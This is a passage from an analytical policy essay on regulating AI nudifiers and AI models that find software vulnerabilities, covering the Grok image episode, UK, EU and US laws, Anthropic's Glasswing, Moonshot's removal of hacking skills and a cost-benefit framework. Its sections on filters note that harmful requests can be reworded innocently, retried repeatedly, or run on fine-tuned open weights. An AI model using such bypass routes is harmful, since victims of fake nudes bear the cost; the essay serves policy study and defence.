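DeepNude, a desktop program released in June 2019, removed most of that work. The user supplied a photo of a woman, and the program replaced her clothes with an invented body. Its anonymous developer withdrew it within days, after press coverage, but copies kept circulating. Newer nudifiers use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture, and their results are far more convincing. A user now needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and the first few images are free (Koever, 2026,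 *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

This wrong used to take hours of skilled work and now takes almost no effort. In Morrow's terms, that matters most when many people are close to the threshold, as seems to be true of teenagers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a finding that 15 per cent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. Few of the pupils responsible would have spent weeks learning Photoshop to make one.

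### Whether a nudifier has a good use

Someone who agrees to a nude picture can pose for it, so a nudifier's main advantage over a camera is that it works without the subject's agreement or knowledge. Some people have a consensual use for one, such as a performer who wants to sell nude images without a photo shoot, but they have good substitutes and would lose little if the app disappeared. Unlike a kitchen knife, a nudifier would probably meet Miller's test for an object with a bad value embedded in it, because the ability to undress anyone in an uploaded photo has no other reasonable justification.

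Many of the websites ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photo has consented, but this seems unlikely to protect anyone, since users can lie. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a test of ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The test harmed nobody, but it also couldn't show how the sites treat photos of real people.

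The most popular sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026. That shows strong demand, though one person can visit many times and not every visit produces an image.

### Downloadable models of real people

Hawkins and his co-authors at the Oxford Internet Institute studied a different source of fake images. People share versions of image models on the websites Civitai and Hugging Face, including some they have trained further to draw one particular person. Civitai listed 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. At least one of these models depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making such a model took as few as 20 photos and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

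The researchers also labelled by hand more than 15,000 versions of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux. They found 2,083 that targeted real people, and 96 per cent of those targeted women.

The researchers didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons, so their figures measure how available these models are, not how many fake nudes people made. Only 0.2 per cent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude", although 14.5 per cent had the tag "sexy". Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags.

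The same data give a rough idea of whom a restriction would affect. Models of real people made up 8.5 per cent of the Stable Diffusion downloads that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai, and 21 per cent of the Flux downloads. Banning either family outright would therefore mostly affect people who were downloading other models, and few of them would be affected if only the models of real people were removed. Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025, according to a news report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), but the copies that people had already downloaded still work.

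### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. The Independent reports that on 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photos. People used it to undress women, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. The European non-profit AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough to produce these images.

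For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women.

Two larger estimates cover Grok's public images. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images posted over eleven days. It counted 12,995 of the sample, or 65 per cent, as sexualised images of men, women or children, which implies about 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

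A random sample of that size has a margin of error below one percentage point, so chance can't explain the gap between 41 and 65 per cent. The two estimates differ mainly in their definitions of sexualised and in whom they included. Neither is a count of victims. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center didn't examine the original photos, the requests or whether anyone had consented. Its total may therefore include invented people and users' pictures of themselves. Still, if only a tenth of the 3 million showed real people who hadn't agreed, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

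X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January. By then the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. The new safeguards probably caused much of the drop, though the paywall had also changed who was requesting images. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

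Other companies had installed safeguards earlier. CIR's *Grok'd*, a report by investigators of online abuse, says that ChatGPT filters unsafe requests before generating an image and that Google's Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content. It concludes that even basic safeguards can be effective, because people had abused both tools far less visibly. This comparison makes the two tools look somewhat safer than they are, because Grok published its pictures on a social network, whereas most abuse of a private chatbot would be invisible to outsiders.

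### What each law targets

The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. That includes a "digital forgery", which a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". It is also a crime to threaten to publish an intimate image, real or fake, in order to intimidate, coerce or extort. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't ban nudifiers or making such images privately, so it does little for a victim until somebody publishes an image or threatens to.

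Britain has gone further. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) describes how, after the Grok episode, the government brought into force an offence of creating such an image or asking someone else to. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* then made it a crime, from 29 June, to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a program, service or other item for generating "purported intimate images" of somebody, or for helping to generate them. The maximum sentence is three years. A prosecutor has to prove that a reasonable person would consider the item to be for that use, but not what the maker intended. The maker has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without consent.

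Possessing a nudifier isn't an offence under that section. However, the same Act separately makes it an offence to possess a tool for making child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

The newest ban is in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act and has applied since 2 December. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable natural person's intimate parts". It also covers realistic material showing such a person in sexually explicit activities. Both are lawful with the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A company may not put a system on the market if either of these is true:

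- Producing the banned material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

The first condition covers nudifiers and the second covers general models. Under the second, a model can fail even if nearly all its uses are lawful, so the rule is stricter than most tests based on a tool's main purpose. It resembles the American "reasonable alternative design" test for defective products. Users break the law only if they set out to make the banned material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

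The ban leaves out partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts, so it would not cover many of Grok's bikini pictures. This gap is surprising because the EU's governments added the ban to their negotiating position only in March 2026, two months after the episode. The Commission's original proposal did not include the ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. British law is broader because it treats body parts covered only by underwear as exposed.

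### Enforcement and app stores

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the EU ban. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, seemed to be gone. One day is too soon to judge any law, but many of these sites are small and based abroad, so fines may not deter them.

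In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommend imposing legal duties on the app stores, payment firms and hosting companies that nudifiers depend on. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found manipulated sexual images of eight, all women, that were still online. Their headline figure of 50 affected members also includes people whose names appeared on pages that linked to a nudifier or in leftover search results.

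App stores can remove a nudifier without waiting for a court. In November 2025 the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no dedicated nudifiers in Apple's or Google's store, though a Google search led to websites that recommended them. Two months later the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported that the two stores carried dozens of apps that could undress people, including some sold as general image tools. The European Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of nudifiers.

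### Testing the definitions on harmless uses

A good definition would ban nudifiers and leave doctors, artists, shops and researchers alone. The table shows how four legitimate uses would probably fare.

| Use | Take It Down Act | British offence on tools | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that shows a patient the likely result of breast surgery | Not covered if the picture stays private | Probably covered, so the maker would need a defence | Allowed with the patient's consent |
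| A nude of a real politician in the style of an oil painting | Not covered, because nobody would mistake it for a photo | Not covered if it doesn't look like a photo | Probably allowed if the body isn't realistic |
| An app for trying on clothes | Not covered | Possibly covered if it shows people in underwear | Allowed if intimate parts stay hidden |
| Tests of whether a nudifier's safeguards work | Not covered if nobody publishes the results | No specific defence for independent researchers | Allowed with consenting volunteers |

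The EU's definition handles medicine best. The regulation mentions mammograms and anatomical simulations, and lets doctors proceed in an emergency when a patient can't consent. Under the British offence, consent matters only in the maker's defence. A prosecutor is very unlikely to charge a company that makes surgical software, but if charged, the company would have to prove it had taken all reasonable steps.

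None of the three laws restricts artists much unless they want to make realistic nudes of real people. In the EU, it is illegal to generate a photorealistic nude of a politician without consent, even as satire. American law is more permissive, because the offence doesn't cover images that are a matter of public concern.

Safety research is the least settled case. *BODYBENCH* (2026) evaluates ways of protecting photos against nudification, and it is hard to test such a defence without trying to defeat it. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. A commercial website that researchers test isn't such a system. The EU's new text expressly protects *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, only in connection with child abuse material.

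British law provides defences for people preventing or investigating crime and for those assisting Ofcom, the communications regulator. An academic could argue that research on safeguards prevents crime, but would have to prove it in court. Mantzarlis suggests a legal safe harbour for testing with real images that people have donated for the purpose. This seems sensible because the EU now requires adequate safeguards, and testers need to be able to check them.

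### Why filters fail in both directions

An operator can filter the user's request, the uploaded photo and the finished picture. None of these shows whether the person depicted has consented, so filters have to rely on clues such as nudity and sexual words. A health charity illustrating a breast examination may trigger a filter, while someone with a harmful aim can describe the picture in innocent terms.

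Most filters score each request and block those above some threshold, so a stricter setting catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless work. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, and 10,000 of them are attempts to undress somebody without consent. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the rest will miss 500 harmful requests and block 19,800 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless.

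On these invented numbers, the filter is well worth having. It wrongly blocks about two harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Most honest users can reword the request or use another tool, whereas a fake nude can distress its victim for years. But the burden is uneven, and a professional medical illustrator might find the model useless.

Filters are weaker than their success rates suggest because users can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but users also learn from their failures. Operators therefore need to watch accounts as well as single requests. CIR found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse on X, so suspending fairly few accounts might have prevented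 much of it.

### Once the weights are public

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't filter requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. At least two of the nudifier sites that Mantzarlis tested sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba has released openly for all sorts of uses.

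Before releasing an image generator, a developer can remove nude images from the training data so that the model is bad at drawing them. But others can train the model further, so Hawkins and colleagues consider it difficult for developers of open models to prevent deepfakes completely.

It is unclear how the EU ban applies to these developers. Training a model on 20 photos for 15 minutes is easy, but it may count as a "significant technical modification", in which case the original developer isn't responsible for the result. Under the regulation, a developer's duty to correct misuse also depends on how it released the system, for example as open source. So a company could probably publish a carefully trained open model without breaking the law, even if others later turned it into a nudifier.

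Someone who builds a website on that model would be breaking the law, and is easier to act against than someone running the model privately at home. A website needs a domain name, a hosting company and usually a way to take payments, and authorities can cut off all of these. Shutting down the websites would stop many of the people who would make a fake nude only if it took one photo and a click, though not a determined user with a powerful computer.

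## AI models that find software vulnerabilities

AI models can help people find a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that someone could use to break in or steal data. A criminal and a company's own security team can read the same code, ask a model the same questions and get the same answers. A filter on an image generator can at least check for nudity, but nothing comparable distinguishes a harmful search for vulnerabilities from a legitimate one.

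After an AI model finds a flaw, a defender has more work to do than an attacker. An attacker needs only one working flaw. They write an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and use it on any computer that still has the flaw. A defender has to find as many flaws as possible, check that each is real, write a *patch* that repairs it without breaking anything else, and get the patch to everyone who runs the software. Users then have to install it. Attackers can also use a published patch to work out where the flaw was, so anyone who hasn't installed the patch may be in more danger than before.

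### When more searching helps the defender

The *offence-defence balance* is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. The term comes from military studies, where it refers to how much each side must invest to win, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people also use it for how tempting, damaging or difficult attacks are. A technology that made attacks more frequent but less damaging would shift the balance in both directions at once.

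In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, asked what happens when both sides invest more. They argued that in some contests, including the search for software flaws, growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use the flaws that the defender missed, and the expected number of these is

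*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find a tenth of them, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. If each finds half, the attacker has 25. But if each finds nine-tenths, the number drops back to 9, because the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker finds. This pattern doesn't hold for every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe thought missiles, for example, probably favour the attacker.

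The model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. If they have repaired only a share *r* when the attack comes, the attacker has *N* × *p* × (1 − *r* × *p*) usable flaws. That number eventually falls as both sides search harder, but only if *r* is more than a half. If defenders repair just a fifth of what they find, the attacker's 9, 25 and 9 usable flaws become about 10, 45 and 74, so more searching always helps the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly argues that the optimistic result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence.

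The model also assumes that attackers and defenders are equally good at searching and that the number of flaws is fixed. Giving defenders a better AI model first is meant to make the first assumption false. The second is doubtful because programmers keep adding code, and patches written by AI can introduce new flaws.

### What the models found

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release. The company gave about 50 organisations early access through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.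 Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website.

By October, Anthropic had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic called this an undercount because only some of the partners had answered its survey.

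The models have also become much better at carrying out attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking tasks. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 could complete 34 of the 50 tasks with its safeguards off. Such tests are easier than most real attacks in some ways, because they often include a deliberate route to success and lack active defenders.

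### What got fixed

Repairs have lagged far behind discoveries, at least in *open-source* software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to a notice on its dashboard that Openwall (2026) quoted. Anthropic said the patch count was low because the programme was young, some projects repair flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

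The first explanation has weakened over time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November. Total findings had grown to 37,966, of which 217 were marked as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

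Dividing the 217 fixes by 37,966 makes the record look worse than it is, because most of the 37,966 were unchecked candidates that maintainers may never have seen. A fairer comparison is with the 1,596 flaws reported by May. Even if all 217 fixes came from that group, they would make up only 14 per cent of it after more than five months. The ledger probably omits many fixes, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, but even 442 would be only 28 per cent of the group. However, Anthropic had sent many of those reports unchecked at maintainers' request, and some presumably described nothing that needed fixing.

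Checking the reported flaws is itself a burden. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of the findings it has reviewed are real. Results from one project aren't enough to refute that figure, which outsiders can't confirm. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the company's refusal to release details a big problem.

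Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws, and business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So *r* in the model above may be high for a large software company and low for a volunteer project, even when both have the same AI model.

VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 flaws and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. That may be right, but we would also expect little exploitation if defenders had found the flaws first. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

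### Early access and vetted access

Anthropic said it held Mythos Preview back because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. It described its first partners as builders and maintainers of software that the internet and other essential infrastructure depend on. Giving them priority is sensible, since one repair by such a company protects many users. But an organisation outside the group couldn't tell from this description whether it qualified.

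Early access was also brief. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 within three weeks of saying that the safeguards weren't ready. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the public version of Anthropic's successor model, Mythos 5.

For models already on sale, Anthropic relies on vetting. Security professionals who apply to its Cyber Verification Program can get one of three levels of access. The Hacker News reports how Opus 5.5 behaved at some of these levels on the 50 CyScenarioBench tasks.

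| Access | Permitted work | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified user | Ordinary use | 50 of 50 |
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | The above, plus authorised attacks on a client's systems | None |
| Specialized | Testing safety systems, for a few verified organisations | Not reported |

These figures show that the safeguards block attacks, but not how often they block ordinary defensive work, which also determines how targeted they are. At the Red Team level, the model completed as many tasks as one with no safeguards, so protection depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic has judged the applicant correctly and whether criminals can get into the applicant's account.

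Vetting has the same weakness here as in the Flipper Zero dispute. Volunteers who maintain small programs may have no paperwork to show, even though volunteer projects have fallen furthest behind.

### Washington steps in

On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on advanced AI. It calls for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials then help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

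Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic reportedly couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. They became available again on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the launch. The administration cleared a wider launch on about 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that no company will now treat a government request as optional, though it accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

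No criteria for these decisions are public. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train models to score just below the threshold if the government published its hacking tests. But without revealing any test, the government could say who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can appeal. American drug law, for comparison, lists the eight factors that officials must consider before they schedule a drug. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that any threshold, public or classified, should only be a first screen. Officials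 should also look at changes made after training and how the developer plans to release the model.

The June controls were also badly targeted. A foreign hospital's security team lost access along with foreign criminals, much as foreign customers once got weaker encryption than Americans. A less noticed part of the June order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. This seems more useful, because defenders are struggling with that work.

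China proposed its own export controls in October. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict AI tools that find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The ban covers technology with few good uses, but the restriction would repeat the mistake of the 2013 rule on intrusion software by covering a technique that defenders need.

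### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers cannot vet the users of an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead tried to make its open model worse at hacking, saying it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot noticed that its models became better at exploiting software flaws with more training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, when the model learns by attempting tasks. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming material. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program.

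A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal of hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). So the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but an attacker can usually try more than three times.

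Attackers can also use an open model from Moonshot's Chinese rival DeepSeek, which scored 85.7 per cent on the same test by Moonshot's own count. The removal therefore denied attackers at most about five percentage points of performance on that test.

Outsiders can at least check Moonshot's principle, which is that K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But closed models refuse many requests. Opus 5.5 blocked every CyScenarioBench task for unverified users, so an open model can be weaker than Opus and still give a criminal more help. The limit on ability also rises whenever closed models improve, so the principle would permit an open model with almost any hacking ability as long as a closed one was better.

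How much the removal hurt defenders is unknown, because Moonshot's comparison covers only exploit writing. Defenders write exploits too, since a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real. A model worse at writing them may produce more false reports like the ones curl received. The model presumably also learned to recognise flaws, and perhaps to repair them, from the same training material.

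The loss may have been small. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a general programming test, less than a point behind Opus 5.5, and repairing flaws depends heavily on general programming skill. Defenders can also use DeepSeek's model, or Claude if they pass Anthropic's checks. An organisation that can't send its code to an outside company would need an open model. Moonshot could settle much of this by testing both versions on finding flaws, rejecting false alarms and writing patches. If the defensive scores fell as much as the exploit score, the removal wasn't targeted.

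### Buying time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that limits on access mainly delay misuse. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A government can track the few companies at the frontier, but it can't permanently keep a given ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it.

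Toner compares this with a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the period between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes generally available. Society should use this period to prepare, for example by helping power and water companies improve their security, building the new abilities into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Toner supports short delays to lengthen the buffer and better forecasting so that it starts earlier.

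The buffer for hacking seems to be a matter of months. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models, ran Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The best American models could also take full control of the target in about 20 of 41 exploit tasks, and K3 in none. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and K3's weights were due for release later in July. K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, so running it takes far more than a home computer.

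If volunteer projects have fixed perhaps a quarter of the vulnerabilities they heard about in May, a buffer of a few months is too short for them, and money for maintainers is worth at least as much as another month's delay. Toner could still be right that the strategy may fail if AI advances very quickly.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose paper Toner was answering, want lasting restrictions. They would track advanced chips, guard the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse. Their best argument is that preparation may never be enough. If a single attack could kill thousands of people, and some systems will always be too old or neglected to repair, every extra year without widely available attack tools is valuable in itself. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* makes a similar argument about fields where attackers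 have an inherent advantage, and suggests that the spread of some biological models may be an unacceptable risk.

This argument is stronger for biology than for software, where defenders can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. It also leaves open how the restrictions would keep working as the necessary computing power gets cheaper. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

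Supporters of open release often say that restrictions would be draconian and wouldn't work anyway. Toner replies that this objection does not reduce the danger. Their better argument is that somebody has to choose who gets early access, and the choice will favour large American companies. Moonshot says that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that hardly anyone reviews. The events of June strengthen the case for open release, because no government can withdraw a model that defenders have already downloaded.

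Attackers and defenders can both use an openly released model, but they won't make equal use of it. A criminal gang will start using a better model as soon as it appears, whereas a small water company with no security staff may never use it. Open release helps the defenders who were already willing and able to search their own code. The others depend on somebody else to find the flaw, write the patch and get them to install it before an attack.

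## When restriction is justified: the cases compared

The seven kinds of tool differ in how they make misuse easy and in how much honest users would lose if a government restricted them.

| Tool | What makes misuse easy | Legitimate use | Who bears the harm | Substitutes | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap or convertible handguns | A low price and small size, or a trigger design that is easy to alter | Disputed for cheap guns, very large for Glocks | People who get shot | Other guns, for criminals and honest buyers | Maryland's approved list, bans on dealer sales |
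| Opioid pills | Crushing a slow-release pill frees the whole dose | Large | Mostly the people who misuse them | Generic pills, heroin, fentanyl | Drug schedules, redesign, one withdrawal |
| Toxic chemicals | Some industrial chemicals are already poisonous | From almost none to enormous | Soldiers and civilians | Chemicals outside the schedules, such as chlorine | A ban on hostile purposes, quantity limits, inspections |
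| Copying and hacking tools | Copies cost almost nothing, and testing a lock takes the same tool as breaking it | Usually large | Copyright owners, people whose property or data gets stolen | Many, often free | Laws based on main purpose or intent |
| Location trackers | Strangers' phones do the tracking | Very large | The person being tracked | GPS trackers | Alerts and a shared standard |
| Image generators and nudifiers | One photo and a click are enough | Almost none for nudifiers, very large for general models | The people in the photos, mostly women | Foreign websites, open models | Bans on nudifiers, required safeguards for general models |
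| AI models that find software flaws | Using one flaw takes less work than repairing them all | Large | Anyone with unpatched software | Open models a few months behind | Early access, vetting, government review |

The controls depend more on how much legitimate use a technology has than on how dangerous it is. Britain and the EU have banned the supply of nudifiers, while companies may still make phosgene, a First World War poison gas, in enormous quantities. Opioid pills usually hurt the person who misuses them, whereas most of the harm from the other tools falls on people who never bought the product.

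The effect of a restriction depends partly on what people use instead. Heroin is more dangerous than the pills it replaced, whereas a stalker has to spend more money and effort to use a GPS tracker than an AirTag. Nearly all the controls came after people had misused the tool, so regulators had at least some evidence to work with. The main exception is AI models that find software flaws, which Anthropic and the US government restricted before most people could use them.

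### Where misuse can be stopped

Anderljung and Hazell designed their framework for AI, but it also applies to the other tools. They divide misuse into three stages, which they call the "Misuse Chain". First somebody gets the capability to do harm, then they use it and cause harm, and then society responds. Maryland's list of approved handguns intervenes at the first stage, taking a fake nude off a website at the second, and prosecuting a stalker at the third.

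Restrictions at the first stage tend to be blunt. For example, a rule that stops a chatbot from writing anything about violence also stops it from helping a novelist with a violent scene. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, therefore prefer to intervene at the later stages wherever that works well enough. Measures at those stages can target someone other than the offender. American law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

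They think restricting capabilities is most likely to be justified under three conditions:

- Measures at the later stages don't work well enough.
- Misuse does a great deal of harm.
- The restriction can reduce misuse with little effect on legitimate use.

In 2025 Anderljung and Hazell published a version of the paper with Moritz von Knebel in *AI & Society*. It keeps these conditions and adds screening DNA orders as an example of restricting something other than AI. The 2023 paper joins the conditions with "and", but *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* requires only "some or all" of them. The looser requirement is better, as a ban on nudifiers shows. The ban fails the third condition because it stops all legitimate uses as well as misuse, but those uses are worth so little that this hardly matters.

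### Value and targetedness

The 2023 paper also gives formulas. The *value ratio* compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use. In the symbols used earlier for net harm, it is

value ratio = (*m* × *h*) ÷ (*u* × *b*)

If the ratio is above 1, the tool does more harm than good.

The *targetedness ratio* expresses a measure's targetedness as a number:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

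The paper's verbal definition turns this ratio upside down, but the formula and the rest of the argument treat a higher ratio as better.

Suppose an image filter flags 80 per cent of abusive requests and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Many abusers give up, which prevents 75 per cent of the harm from the flagged requests. Most honest users reword their requests, so only half the value of the flagged harmless requests is lost. Overall, the filter prevents 60 per cent of the harm and destroys 5 per cent of the value. Its targetedness ratio is 8 × 1.5, or 12.

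Multiplying the value ratio by the targetedness ratio gives a score. A score above 1 means the harm the measure prevents is greater than the value it destroys.

Both totals should include effects on third parties. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in blocking it, so spam filters have made email more useful for everyone. But restricting access to an advanced AI model can prevent academics from examining it for faults.

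An estimate of a tool's harm should include only the harm the tool adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends this for AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, using risk models that separate the harm people would do without AI from the extra harm AI makes possible.

### A worked example

Suppose a tool's legitimate uses are worth $10 million a year and its misuses cost $20 million, so the value ratio is 2. A regulator can ban the tool or require one of two filters.

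| Measure | Harm prevented | Use lost | Score | Net gain | Net gain if half the blocked misusers switch tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 100% ($20m) | 100% ($10m) | 2 | $10m | $0 |
| Strong filter | 60% ($12m) | 5% ($0.5m) | 24 | $11.5m | $5.5m |
| Light filter | 40% ($8m) | 2% ($0.2m) | 40 | $7.8m | $3.8m |

The light filter has the highest score, but it has a lower net gain than either of the other measures. The score is the harm prevented for each dollar of lost use, so a measure can score very well while preventing little harm. The two are related as follows:

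net gain = use lost × (score − 1)

Comparing the effects of each further step is more helpful. Replacing the light filter with the strong one prevents another $4 million of harm and costs honest users $0.3 million. Going from the strong filter to a ban prevents another $8 million of harm but costs $9.5 million, so the regulator should stop at the strong filter.

The last column assumes that half the blocked misusers switch to something equally harmful and that honest users have no alternative. If the misusers' substitute is twice as harmful, as heroin may be for people who switch from pills, restriction no longer reduces total harm. The ban then causes a net loss of $10 million, and the strong filter causes one of $0.5 million.

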